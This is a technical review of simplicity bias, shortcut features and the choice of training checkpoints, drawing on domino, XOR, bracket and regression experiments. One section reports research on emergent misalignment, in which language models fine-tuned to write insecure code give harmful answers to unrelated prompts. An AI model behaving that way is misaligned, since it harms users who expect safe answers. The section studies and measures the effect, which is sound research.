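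By this measure, the Transformers had a stronger simplicity bias than the MLPs, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. At the same width setting, the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters, and they were trained with dropout, weight decay and a lower learning rate.

With a fixed number of training steps, additional examples could lower a Transformer's final accuracy. In one comparison, Paren doubled the width, doubled the steps to 20,000 and raised the number of examples from 8,000 to 240,000, but the larger run did worse. At 256 examples per step, the smaller run used each example 320 times on average, and the larger one 21 times. On the largest datasets, accuracy on the training examples stayed low too, so the networks had not yet learned the parity at all. When the number of steps rose in proportion to the data, the Transformers could learn longer parities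 with more examples, but they still progressed more slowly on parities they had only partly learned.

The compression account cannot explain this effect because it assumes that training always finds the best rule for the data. Even when the best rule for a larger dataset uses the complex feature, the network may still rely on the simple one when training stops. Comparisons across dataset sizes therefore need to report training accuracy and the number of passes over the data as well as the test score.

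### What depends on plain gradient descent

The preference for a linear coordinate over a many-banded one persisted through nearly every change Shah and colleagues made. It appeared with three optimisers, four activation functions, dropout and weight decay, and with initial weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size. The preference is plausible even in lazy training, because fixed random features also fit a straight boundary far more easily than a seven-band one. So it doesn't require tiny initial weights or neurons that turn toward a few directions.

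The order and separation of learning are more easily disrupted. Full-batch Muon removes the one-by-one order in linear networks, and noise restores only part of it. The exact threshold of Jarvis and colleagues and the four-direction theorems of Tsoy and Konstantinov both rely on small differences in growth rate that build up as the weights grow from small values over a long period. On the staircase data, networks trained with Adam still prefer the shortcut early on but do not keep depending on it. On the Gaussian clusters, Adam changes the directions themselves.

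Neither gradient descent nor optimisers such as Adam and Muon are reliably better on shortcut data. Gradient descent did better when the true feature was stronger than the shortcut, as with the faint pixel, and Adam or Muon did better in several tests with a strong shortcut. The best time to stop training should therefore also depend on the optimiser and on which feature is stronger. In the staircase experiment with Adam, the network lost the shortcut as training went on, so an early checkpoint would have been a poor choice.

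## Image experiments on intermediate checkpoints

For image networks, Tsoy and Konstantinov predicted the reverse of what happened with Adam on the staircase data. They expected a network trained on data with a perfectly reliable shortcut to become a worse starting point for new data the longer it trained, and they tested this by comparing checkpoints.

### From the theorem to a hypothesis

Tsoy and Konstantinov's theorem on long training concerns XOR-like data, where neurons outside four directions lose their share of the weights. They suggest that something similar happens whenever a simple feature is enough to classify every training example. Training would keep enlarging that feature relative to the others. If a new classifier were later fitted to the network's features, the ones useful to it would then be very small relative to the rest. Features from the middle of training, before this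 gap has become large, should therefore transfer better than features from the end.

This conjecture does not follow from the proof, which covers two-layer networks on data without a shortcut and gives no rate for the loss of share. The proof also does not show that the features left behind would help with any other task.

Images also lack a formal measure of simplicity. In these experiments, the handwritten digit counts as the simple feature only because networks learn to recognise digits much more easily than objects in photographs.

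### The domino test

Tsoy and Konstantinov used a ten-class version of the dominoes dataset. Each image joins an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the label is the class of the photograph. In the training set, each class has its own digit, so all cars appear with a 1. In the test set, the digits are random. They held back a quarter of each set, trained on the remaining 37,500 training images, fitted probes on the remaining 7,500 test images, and scored the probes on the 2,500 held-back test images.

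They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, for 256 epochs using SGD with momentum and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. To imitate the small initialisation of the theorems, they multiplied all the initial weights by $2^{-5}$, or 1/32. The learning rate rose to 0.125 over the first 32 epochs and then fell steadily to zero.

At successive checkpoints, they froze the network, computed its last-layer features for the mismatched images, and rescaled them to a common overall size. They then fitted a logistic regression probe to predict the photograph's class from these features, once with a light penalty on large coefficients and once with no penalty.

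Probe accuracy on the photograph's class peaked at about 45%, compared with 10% for guessing and about 90% for the same training recipe on plain CIFAR-10. A probe for the digit scored about 99%. The last layer thus contained almost all the information about the digit and much less about the photograph.

The 45% may have little to do with learning about photographs. Accuracy rose quickly at the start of training, and Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that even features for reading digits classify photographs better than random features do. Kirichenko and colleagues found support for this in their two-class dominoes with cars and trucks. They trained a network on the digits alone, then fitted a probe using complete dominoes. The probe scored 61.4%, about the same as a probe on a network trained on perfectly matched pairs.

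Networks of this kind do even worse without a new probe. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), a ReLU network trained on collages of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images did no better than chance (10%) on the CIFAR-10 part. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports a similar result for a two-class version, where accuracy was 99.85% when the photographs were random and 48.05% when the digits were random.

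### The fall and its controls

Accuracy with the lightly penalised probe fell by 8.13 points between epochs 64 and 256. Tsoy and Konstantinov report a p-value of about one in a million, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. They also varied the initial weights, the probe and the training data.

| Initial weights | Probe | Training pairs | Late change in probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
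| 1/32 of usual | light penalty | all matched | −8.13 ± 0.80 points |
| usual | light penalty | all matched | −6.43 ± 2.43 points |
| 1/32 of usual | no penalty | all matched | no fall |
| 1/32 of usual | light penalty | 5% mismatched | no fall |

The unpenalised probe kept its accuracy, but its coefficients grew to about 50 times those of the penalised one. Training had therefore shrunk the information about the photographs without erasing it. Some of the increase may come from tiny directions that contain only noise, because an unpenalised probe puts large coefficients on those too.

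The size of the penalty indicates how far the features must have shrunk. The penalised probe minimises

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + 1000\sum_{i=1}^{7500}\ell_i,$$

where $w$ contains the coefficients and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Suppose the rescaled layer has overall size 1 and a useful feature has size $s$. To change the output by 1, the probe needs a coefficient of $1/s$, which costs $1/(2s^2)$. If the feature lowers the average loss by 0.1, it saves $1000 \times 7500 \times 0.1 = 750{,}000$. The penalty outweighs this only if $s$ is below about 0.0008. So if the penalty caused the fall, the lost features had probably shrunk to around a thousandth of the layer's overall size.

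Whether this matters in practice depends on how one trains the next classifier. Plain gradient descent on a linear classifier learns from a feature of size $s$ at a speed proportional to $s^2$, so a feature a thousand times smaller takes about a million times as many steps. Short training on new data would miss such small features almost entirely, though an exact fit without a regularization penalty could still use them.

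The mismatched pairs may matter most for real data. Tsoy and Konstantinov gave about 5% of the training images the wrong digit, which is roughly 1,900 images. The network still relied mainly on the digits, but the late fall in probe accuracy disappeared. With perfectly matched pairs, a network that only reads digits can bring its loss as close to zero as it likes. With 5% of pairs mismatched, and the wrong digits spread evenly over the other nine classes, the average loss of such a network cannot go below

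$$-0.95\ln 0.95 - 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{9} \approx 0.31.$$

To reduce the loss further, the network has to use the photographs, even if only to memorise the exceptions, so features of the photographs keep receiving a gradient. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that networks learned the photographs much better when some pairs did not match. With 95% or 99% of pairs matched, probes did better than on a network trained on digits alone, but with perfect matching on cars and trucks they did not.

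Many real shortcuts have exceptions too. In Waterbirds, 5% of the training pictures are also mismatched. The domino result is therefore a poor guide to such data unless the shortcut is almost perfect.

The fall was smaller in the run with ordinary initial weights, which Tsoy and Konstantinov take as a sign that lazier training helps. But the two falls differ by only 1.7 points, less than the uncertainty of 2.43 on the second. The run does show that the fall does not require unusually small initial weights.

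Comparing the checkpoints took 7,500 labelled mismatched images for the probes alone. Adding about a quarter as many to the training set was enough to remove the fall, so someone with 7,500 of these images could do that instead.

All of these runs use one family of images. The preference for simple features is not always harmful. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) studied fine-tuned CLIP models, which had been pretrained on captioned images. On iWildCam, a set of camera-trap wildlife photographs, strengthening the simplicity bias improved the out-of-distribution accuracy of convolutional networks, while a vision Transformer did better with a weaker bias.

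### Weight decay and the memory of the starting point

Weight decay could explain the late fall without the mechanism in the theorem. Gradient flow in the theorem includes no weight decay, but in the image experiment a weight that receives no gradient shrinks at every step. If $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$, plain SGD shrinks such a weight by a factor of about $e^{-T}$, with

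$$T = \lambda\sum_k \eta_k.$$

Das and colleagues use this sum to estimate how quickly training erases the effects of initialisation. With $\lambda = 0.0005$ and the schedule of Tsoy and Konstantinov, it comes to about 1.5 between epochs 64 and 256. Their momentum of 0.9 makes the effective steps ten times larger, which raises the sum to 15. A weight with no gradient would then shrink by a factor of $e^{15}$, or about three million. Noise from the random batches keeps real weights from shrinking that much, but the effect could still be far stronger than the slow loss of share under gradient flow.

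The experiments of Das and colleagues with different initial scales suggest the same conclusion. Extending low-learning-rate SGD from 300 to 5,000 epochs left the spread in test accuracy between those scales almost unchanged, at about 26 points. Weight decay reduced the spread. At a higher learning rate and a batch size of 128, it was 17.4 points with a total of $T \approx 0.94$ and below 1 point with $T \approx 4.7$. The well-tuned recipe that removed the spread completely used the same momentum and weight decay as Tsoy and Konstantinov's, and a slightly lower peak learning rate.

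The accuracy of these networks therefore still depended on their initial scale after long training, unless they were regularised. This is indirect evidence about the dominoes, because a network's accuracy can stop depending on the initial scale while some of its random features survive. It is consistent with the similar falls at the two initial scales in the domino test.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found a related pattern in practical networks for image classification, image generation, speech and language. The effective rank of their weight matrices generally fell during training, meaning that the weights became concentrated in fewer directions. Stronger weight decay made the rank fall further.

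A domino run without weight decay, which Tsoy and Konstantinov's controls do not include, would help to separate the explanations. If the fall remained, that would support the mechanism they propose, but if it disappeared, weight decay would be the more likely cause.

### Reading earlier layers

The fall could also be specific to the last layer. Late in training, the last-layer features of all examples in a class tend to move toward a single point (neural collapse). In a domino network that relies only on digits, images with the same digit would end up close together even if their photographs differed. The differences between photographs would shrink but not vanish, which would produce the results Tsoy and Konstantinov observed with the two kinds of probe.

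They distinguish simplicity bias from neural collapse partly by timing, since simplicity bias appears early in training and collapse appears at the end. But probe accuracy fell late in training, so the timing does not rule out collapse as the cause.

Neural collapse is weaker in earlier layers, according to the overview in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026). The overview also describes the "tunnel effect", which Masarczyk and colleagues reported in 2023. In this effect, early layers make the classes linearly separable, and later layers compress the resulting representations, which hurts performance on out-of-distribution data.

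If so, someone with a finished network could use an earlier layer instead of an earlier checkpoint. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, fitted linear probes to each layer of publicly available trained networks. When they fitted the probes to plentiful out-of-distribution examples, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the last one by 16.8 points on a version of MNIST with misleading colours, 6.3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points on corrupted CIFAR-100. Vision Transformers benefited much less, changing by +1.1, +1.3 and −0.2 points on the same three datasets.

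Earlier layers helped even when the probes were trained only on the original training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ResNets in that setting. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with several shortcuts.

| Dataset | Probe on the last layer | Probe on the best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

Uselis and Oh call this zero-shot, but they used labelled OOD examples to choose the layer. When enough labelled OOD examples are also used to fit the probe, the earlier layer's advantage can disappear. On Waterbirds, the second-to-last layer then scored 94.0% and the last layer 93.9%. The last layer still contained the information, but fitting a probe to use it well required OOD examples.

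To explain the gains, they measure how far test images from each group lie from training images of the same group, relative to the distances among the training images. For minority groups in CelebA and MultiCelebA, this mismatch was largest in the last layer, so a classifier fitted to that layer's representations of the training images worked less well on the test images.

All of these networks had finished training, so the experiments do not show whether the last layer had been better earlier in training. Probing several layers at each domino checkpoint would show this. If earlier layers kept their accuracy while the last layer lost 8 points, using one of those layers would make an earlier checkpoint unnecessary.

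### Training that is too rich

Based on their results, Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest lazier training, early stopping, and additional normalisation layers to keep simple features from becoming disproportionately large. They warn that lazier training or early stopping may reduce accuracy on ordinary test data.

Separate evidence suggests a limit on how rich training should be. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and varied how rich training was by rescaling the network's output. They then fitted linear probes to the last layer to classify images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Probe accuracy improved as training became richer, up to a setting of about 0.1 on their scale, and dropped sharply at about 1.0. Accuracy on both standard and corrupted CIFAR-10 images kept improving, so neither measure indicated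 the drop.

Chou and colleagues explain the drop by the shape of the clouds that the images of each class form in the feature layer. If $R$ is the width of a typical cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and $D$ is the number of dimensions over which it spreads, then the ease of separating the clouds with linear classifiers is roughly

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D}.$$

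Doubling $R$ from 1 to 2 at $D = 20$ lowers $\alpha$ from 0.10 to about 0.06. In VGG-11, an 11-layer network, very rich training made the CIFAR-100 clouds wider and aligned their spread more closely with the centres of other clouds. In a ResNet-18, the number of dimensions increased instead.

This work compares training settings, not stages of training, and its data contain no deliberate shortcut. It supports the claim that strong adaptation to one task can damage features for another, but it does not show that features peak partway through a single run. Very lazy training also did poorly, so the advice to train more lazily has limits. Chou and colleagues did follow VGG-11 over time on CIFAR-10 and found that the clouds kept changing shape long after accuracy had levelled off, so features can still be changing when the accuracy curve is flat.

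Networks can also lose useful behaviour late in training for reasons other than shortcuts. *VISTA* (2026) followed a network trained on CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels randomised. Checkpoints from the middle of training correctly classified many validation images that earlier and later checkpoints got wrong. The cause was probably not a shortcut, because these images came from the same distribution as the training images and the wrong labels gave the network something harmful to memorise.

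### Recovering the neglected photographs

Refitting the last layer is one of several methods for recovering what a domino network has neglected, but it recovers only part of it. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that refitting raised accuracy on a dataset of joined MNIST and CIFAR images from 49.24% to 68.12%, compared with 87.75% for a baseline network. On broader categories, the network trained with the shortcut scored 96.83% and the baseline 98.30%, so the shortcut had mainly reduced the network's ability to make finer distinctions.

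Changing the network before training can also shift which features it relies on. In the collage experiments of *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, replacing ReLU with an activation function optimised for CIFAR-10 clearly changed the course of training, but accuracy on the CIFAR-10 part stayed below that of a network trained on photographs without a competing digit.

Yunis tried to make new networks learn the photographs from the same perfectly matched data. The images showed either a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck, and the networks had four layers. After training a network to convergence, Yunis took the three input directions that each weight matrix amplified most. The next network started from fresh weights and could not use those directions, because every gradient was projected away from them:

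$$\nabla W \leftarrow \nabla W\,(I - VV^{\mathsf T}).$$

The columns of $V$ are the blocked directions, and their number grew after every round. The method treats these strongest directions as the simple features, so it needs no information about which half of the image is the shortcut.

In the first round, the network did not use the photographs. Exchanging the digits 0 and 1 made almost every answer wrong, while exchanging cars and trucks changed nothing. In later rounds, exchanging the photographs caused errors on more than 60% of the images, so the networks had learned to use them even though the training data contained no mismatched pairs. Their error on matched validation images also rose, because the photographs are harder to classify than the digits. Training with Muon instead of blocking directions did not make the networks use the photographs.

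Yunis also fitted probes to the combined middle layers of five networks. The probes distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1 ± 0.5% accuracy for networks from early rounds and 69.3 ± 3.9% for those from late rounds. Yunis takes this as confirmation that later networks extract more from the photographs, but the difference is about as large as the uncertainty in the second figure. The change in the networks' own answers is much clearer. The early networks' answers hardly depended on the photographs, yet probes of their middle layers still did better than chance. Each round also starts a new network, so the early and late rounds are not checkpoints of a single run.

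The method did not carry over to larger image networks. Yunis trained groups of ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet images and probed their combined features on CIFAR-100. Networks with blocked directions scored 30.4%, compared with 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Directly penalising similarity between the networks' responses raised the score to 35.7%, but the same penalty did not help language models. Yunis suspects that the larger networks got around the blocked directions by learning much the same features in rearranged form.

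## Checkpoint comparisons in other tasks and models

In the domino test, features from the middle of training transferred better than those from the end. Results from other tasks are mixed. On noisy XOR data and in a bracket-matching task, networks learn the general rule late or not at all, so stopping early would miss it. In a regression task for small transformers, and in some fine-tuned language models, networks perform well early in training and get worse later.

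### Noisy XOR labels

In *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied XOR data with some wrong labels. The examples form four Gaussian clouds in a high-dimensional space, centred at $\pm\mu_1$ for the positive class and $\pm\mu_2$ for the negative class. Only the incoming weights of the ReLU network change during training, and they start extremely close to zero. They proved that, with high probability, the network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, after one step of gradient descent, while its accuracy on new examples is still about 50%. Some steps later, it classifies almost all new examples correctly while still fitting the wrong labels. Researchers call this delayed change from memorising to generalising "grokking".

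After the first step, the positive and negative neurons together compute a nearly linear function:

$$f(x) \approx \frac{\alpha}{8n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The experiments used 200 examples in 40,000 dimensions, with 5% of the labels wrong and cluster centres at a distance of about 35 from the origin. If $x$ is a training example, the sum includes the product of $x$ with itself, about 41,000, multiplied by its own label. The other 199 terms typically add up to only about 13,000 in either direction, so the output has the sign of the label, right or wrong. A new example has no such term. A linear function also gives opposite answers at $\mu_1$ and $-\mu_1$, which belong to the same class, so it can be right on only half of the clusters.

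Later steps break this symmetry. A random neuron initially responds to about half of each cluster, but by chance it might respond to seven more examples around $\mu_1$ than around $-\mu_1$. If the neuron is positive, the first step then moves it slightly toward $\mu_1$. On the scale of the numbers above, this adds about 8,800 to its response to every example in that cluster, compared with noise of only around 2,000. The neuron now responds to nearly all the correctly labelled examples around $\mu_1$ but still to only about half of those around $-\mu_1$, so every further step moves it toward $\mu_1$. When it responds to examples around $\pm\mu_2$, they mostly push it away, so it builds up little weight in those directions.

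The delay is short when measured in steps. The theorem guarantees good accuracy from step $Cn^{0.01}$ to step $\sqrt n$, but not beyond. The constant $C$ is unspecified, and $n^{0.01}$ is only 1.15 for a million examples. In the experiments, the neurons had visibly aligned with the cluster centres by step 15. When Xu and colleagues made the steps 10,000 times smaller, both fitting and generalisation happened later.

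The test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, apart from the corrected labels, so this is not out-of-distribution generalisation. Even on such data, the best time to stop depends on how far apart the clusters are. In earlier work by Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, where the clusters stand out more clearly from the noise, the network classified clean test data correctly before it fitted the wrong labels.

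### Two rules for brackets

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) directly tests the out-of-distribution (OOD) behaviour of 270 small transformers trained to decide whether strings of brackets are valid. The training data fit two rules. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to follow the opening bracket it matches. Every training string satisfies both rules, like `(())`, or neither, like `))`. The OOD test consists of 1,000 strings that satisfy only the counting rule, such as `))((`. A network that follows the nesting rule rejects all of them.

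Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary validation strings within 900,000 training examples. On the OOD strings, 66 of the 270 networks followed the counting rule every time, 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, and only three followed it every time. Networks that settled on the nesting rule often did so long after their validation accuracy had converged. Stopping at convergence would have missed this change, but most networks did not adopt the nesting rule with further training either.

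No one-layer network learned nesting, and two-layer networks were more likely to learn it than three-layer ones. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks toward nesting but one- and three-layer networks toward counting.

Some early checkpoints scored well for uninteresting reasons. At the start of training, networks tended to reject OOD strings, which counts as correct in this test, before they had learned either rule. Many one-layer networks later scored about 55% for a while, then ended at 0%. Saved checkpoints from this middle phase classified the OOD strings almost entirely by their first bracket, and about 55% of those strings begin with a closing bracket. The only thing these networks had learned about nesting was that a valid string cannot begin that way.

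### A general solution that disappears

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) follows up an observation by Panwar and colleagues (2024) that some transformers find a general solution and then lose it. Each input is a sequence of up to 16 pairs $(x, y)$, where $y = t\cdot x$ plus noise, and $x$ and $t$ have eight dimensions. Each sequence uses one vector $t$, called the task, which in training is chosen from a fixed list of $M$ vectors. The network has to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the pairs before it.

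There are two good ways to estimate the task. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, works for any task:

$$\hat t = (X^{\mathsf T}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}Y.$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ contain the earlier pairs, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The other method takes an average of the $M$ training tasks, weighted by how well each fits the earlier pairs:

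$$\hat t = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m t_m, \qquad w_m \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m\cdot x_j)^2\Big).$$

The weighted average is the best possible predictor for the training distribution, but it does worse than ridge regression on new tasks because it can only combine the training tasks.

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers for 150,000 steps and measured their loss on new tasks during training. The table gives some of the results.

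| Tasks in training | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Solution at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | weighted average |
| 16 | 2,570 | weighted average |
| 64 | 9,200 | weighted average |
| 128 | 14,700 | weighted average |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge regression |

With very few tasks, the network goes straight to the weighted average. With 16 to 128 tasks, it first approaches ridge regression and then moves away from it, so with 64 tasks the checkpoint that performs best on new tasks comes after about 6% of training. With 362 tasks or more, the network approaches ridge regression and stays close to it.

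To explain this, Carroll and colleagues borrow a result from Bayesian statistics. With $n$ examples, Bayesian inference prefers the solution with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda\ln n,$$

where $L$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity, roughly as an effective number of parameters. Ridge regression has a higher loss on the training tasks, but with enough tasks it is also the less complex solution, because it does not need to store them. Suppose its loss is 0.01 higher and its complexity is 20 lower. Bayesian inference then prefers it up to about 20,000 examples and the weighted average beyond that. If the difference in loss is only 0.001, the switch comes at about 250,000 examples. Adding tasks makes the two losses more similar and the weighted average more complex, so the switch comes later.

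The measured losses and complexities broadly follow this pattern, although the estimated complexity of the weighted average stopped increasing beyond 32 tasks. However, gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and the theory implies that networks should always move away from ridge regression eventually. Carroll and colleagues do not know why networks trained on many tasks never did.

This is almost the opposite of what Tsoy and Konstantinov proposed for the dominoes, because the network replaces a simple solution with a more complex one that fits the training tasks better.

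### Fine-tuning on narrow tasks

Large language models can show a similar pattern. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code sometimes makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and looked for it in 12 open models. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it with both random seeds.

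For each of the seven affected open-model runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint that was not significantly worse than the same model fine-tuned on secure code. In five of the seven, this checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the coding task, and the average over all seven was 93%. The absence of a significant difference does not prove that these checkpoints were unaffected. The approach failed on a second task, which was to give reckless medical advice. The broad misbehaviour appeared early in training, and no checkpoint avoided it while retaining 90% of the task.

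*BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that constraining a model's internal features prevented the misbehaviour for one pass through the data, but that it returned with further training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misbehaviour mostly increased as the training loss fell. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a model that learned just as much and behaved clearly better. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that results in this area can depend on superficial properties of the data, such as response length.

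The cause may be that fine-tuning partly undoes these models' earlier safety training, rather than simplicity bias. Consistent with this, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that general misbehaviour is easier for a model to learn than misbehaviour limited to one task. This resembles simplicity bias, but it suggests that general misbehaviour should appear early in training, as it did with the medical advice, not late, as it did with the code.

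### Choosing a checkpoint without OOD data

Except on the noisy XOR clusters, the researchers in all of these studies needed test data from outside the training distribution to find out which checkpoint generalised best. Someone who does not yet know how the data will change cannot run such a test.

An early attempt to get around this looked for shortcuts inside the network. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) fitted a simple classifier to each layer and measured the "prediction depth" of each example, the number of layers after which the classifiers' answer stops changing. A very easy shortcut gives many examples a low prediction depth. On images of Japanese characters, the average depth was about 5 layers, but adding a white patch whose position indicated the class reduced it to about 1. In a set of chest X-rays, a group of examples with suspiciously low depth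 appeared in the first epoch, although the accuracy curves showed no sign of a problem. The early layers were responding to irrelevant marks, including the chest drains used to treat the disease that the network was supposed to detect.

The method needs no OOD data, but someone must judge whether the task should be that easy. It also does not identify the best checkpoint. In the X-ray network, the low-depth group stayed about the same size throughout training, so its size could not show when reliance on the shortcut worsened.

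Other methods try to rank checkpoints directly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, consider only checkpoints with nearly the best accuracy on the original data and choose the one with the most reliable probabilities. This raised average accuracy on new data by only 0.2 percentage points, but the method was mainly meant to improve the probabilities. *TopoGeoScore* (2026) proposes a score based on the geometry of a network's internal features, also using only the original data. *Neural Coherence* (2025) compares how internal activations develop on the original and the new data, so it needs a few examples of the new data.

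Choosing the wrong checkpoint can greatly reduce out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In a test on CIFAR images in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026), a late checkpoint, from epoch 199, had the highest OOD accuracy, 89.75%. Selecting by one geometric score correctly gave this checkpoint, but selecting by another gave epoch 60, where accuracy was only 71.25%.

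Li and colleagues could predict the bracket networks' OOD behaviour from their attention patterns on ordinary strings. Some attention heads distinguished the positions that break the nesting rule from those that do not. Among two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the OOD strings, and 68% of the networks that scored above 50% had one. The researchers compared finished networks, not checkpoints, and knew in advance which two rules to look for. The patterns did not always cause the behaviour, since disabling the most common type improved OOD accuracy.

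### Forecasting a decline

In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (October 2026), Monin tried to predict a decline in OOD accuracy before it happened. Small convolutional networks learned to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on images in which one coloured pixel always indicated the correct class. The OOD images had no such pixel. In many runs, OOD accuracy rose with ordinary accuracy at first, then fell behind. In those runs, an earlier checkpoint would have been better even without fitting a new classifier.

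Monin recorded nine quantities during training, including the loss, the size of the gradient and the network's confidence. A logistic regression used their values over the past 100 steps to predict whether a lasting gap of more than five points between ordinary and OOD accuracy would begin within the next 200 steps. On held-out runs, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for a prediction based only on the number of steps.

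On runs that never declined, the method gave a false alarm at about 3% of steps, or about 350 steps in a full run of 12,000, so someone who stopped at the first alarm could often stop too early. On a fully connected network, accuracy fell to 58%, or to 65% when the method used only the network's confidence and a related measure of uncertainty.

The study uses one simple task and one perfectly reliable shortcut. Monin also needed OOD data to label the runs used to train the predictor, and left out runs that declined too soon to provide enough earlier measurements. The result shows that a warning signal can exist in the training process, but it is unknown whether one exists for other shortcuts or larger networks.

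### Comparing the cases

The table compares the five cases in which researchers followed a network's answers during training. The "easy rule" is the rule networks tend to find first or most easily, except in the last row, where it is the pixel.

| Task | Does the training data contradict the easy rule? | General solution compared with the specific one | What the test measures | Better checkpoint |
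|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy XOR clusters | No | More complex boundary | New data from the same distribution | Later |
| Brackets | No | More complex | Strings on which the rules disagree | Later, if the network learns nesting |
| In-context regression, 16–128 tasks | Slightly, since it fits the training tasks less well | Simpler | New regression tasks | Earlier |
| Insecure code | No | Unclear | Unrelated prompts | Earlier, in affected runs |
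| Digits with a pixel | No | More complex boundary | Digits without the pixel | Earlier, in many runs |

Counterexamples help when the easy rule is wrong, as in XOR data with a shortcut, but networks can also improve without them. On the noisy XOR clusters, the network's outputs are still tiny after it has fitted every label, so all the examples continue to influence the neurons' updates nearly equally. In the regression task, the easy rule is also the general one, and training data that contradicts it drives the network away from it.

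Complexity is a better, though imperfect, guide to the order of learning. Networks learned the more complex solution later on the XOR clusters, in the bracket task and in the regression task, so the best checkpoint was late when that solution was the general one and early when it was not. The pixel is an exception, because a threshold on one input is about as simple as a rule can be, yet many networks learned to read the digits before they came to depend on it. This is probably because a single pixel makes small neurons grow more slowly than the strokes of a digit, which cover many pixels.

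Unlike all five cases, the domino test measured how well a new classifier could use the network's features. The regression transformers stop using the general solution, but a new classifier might still recover it from their hidden layers. Fitting linear probes for the ridge estimate to the checkpoints from steps 9,200 and 150,000 of the 64-task run would show whether the features themselves had become worse.
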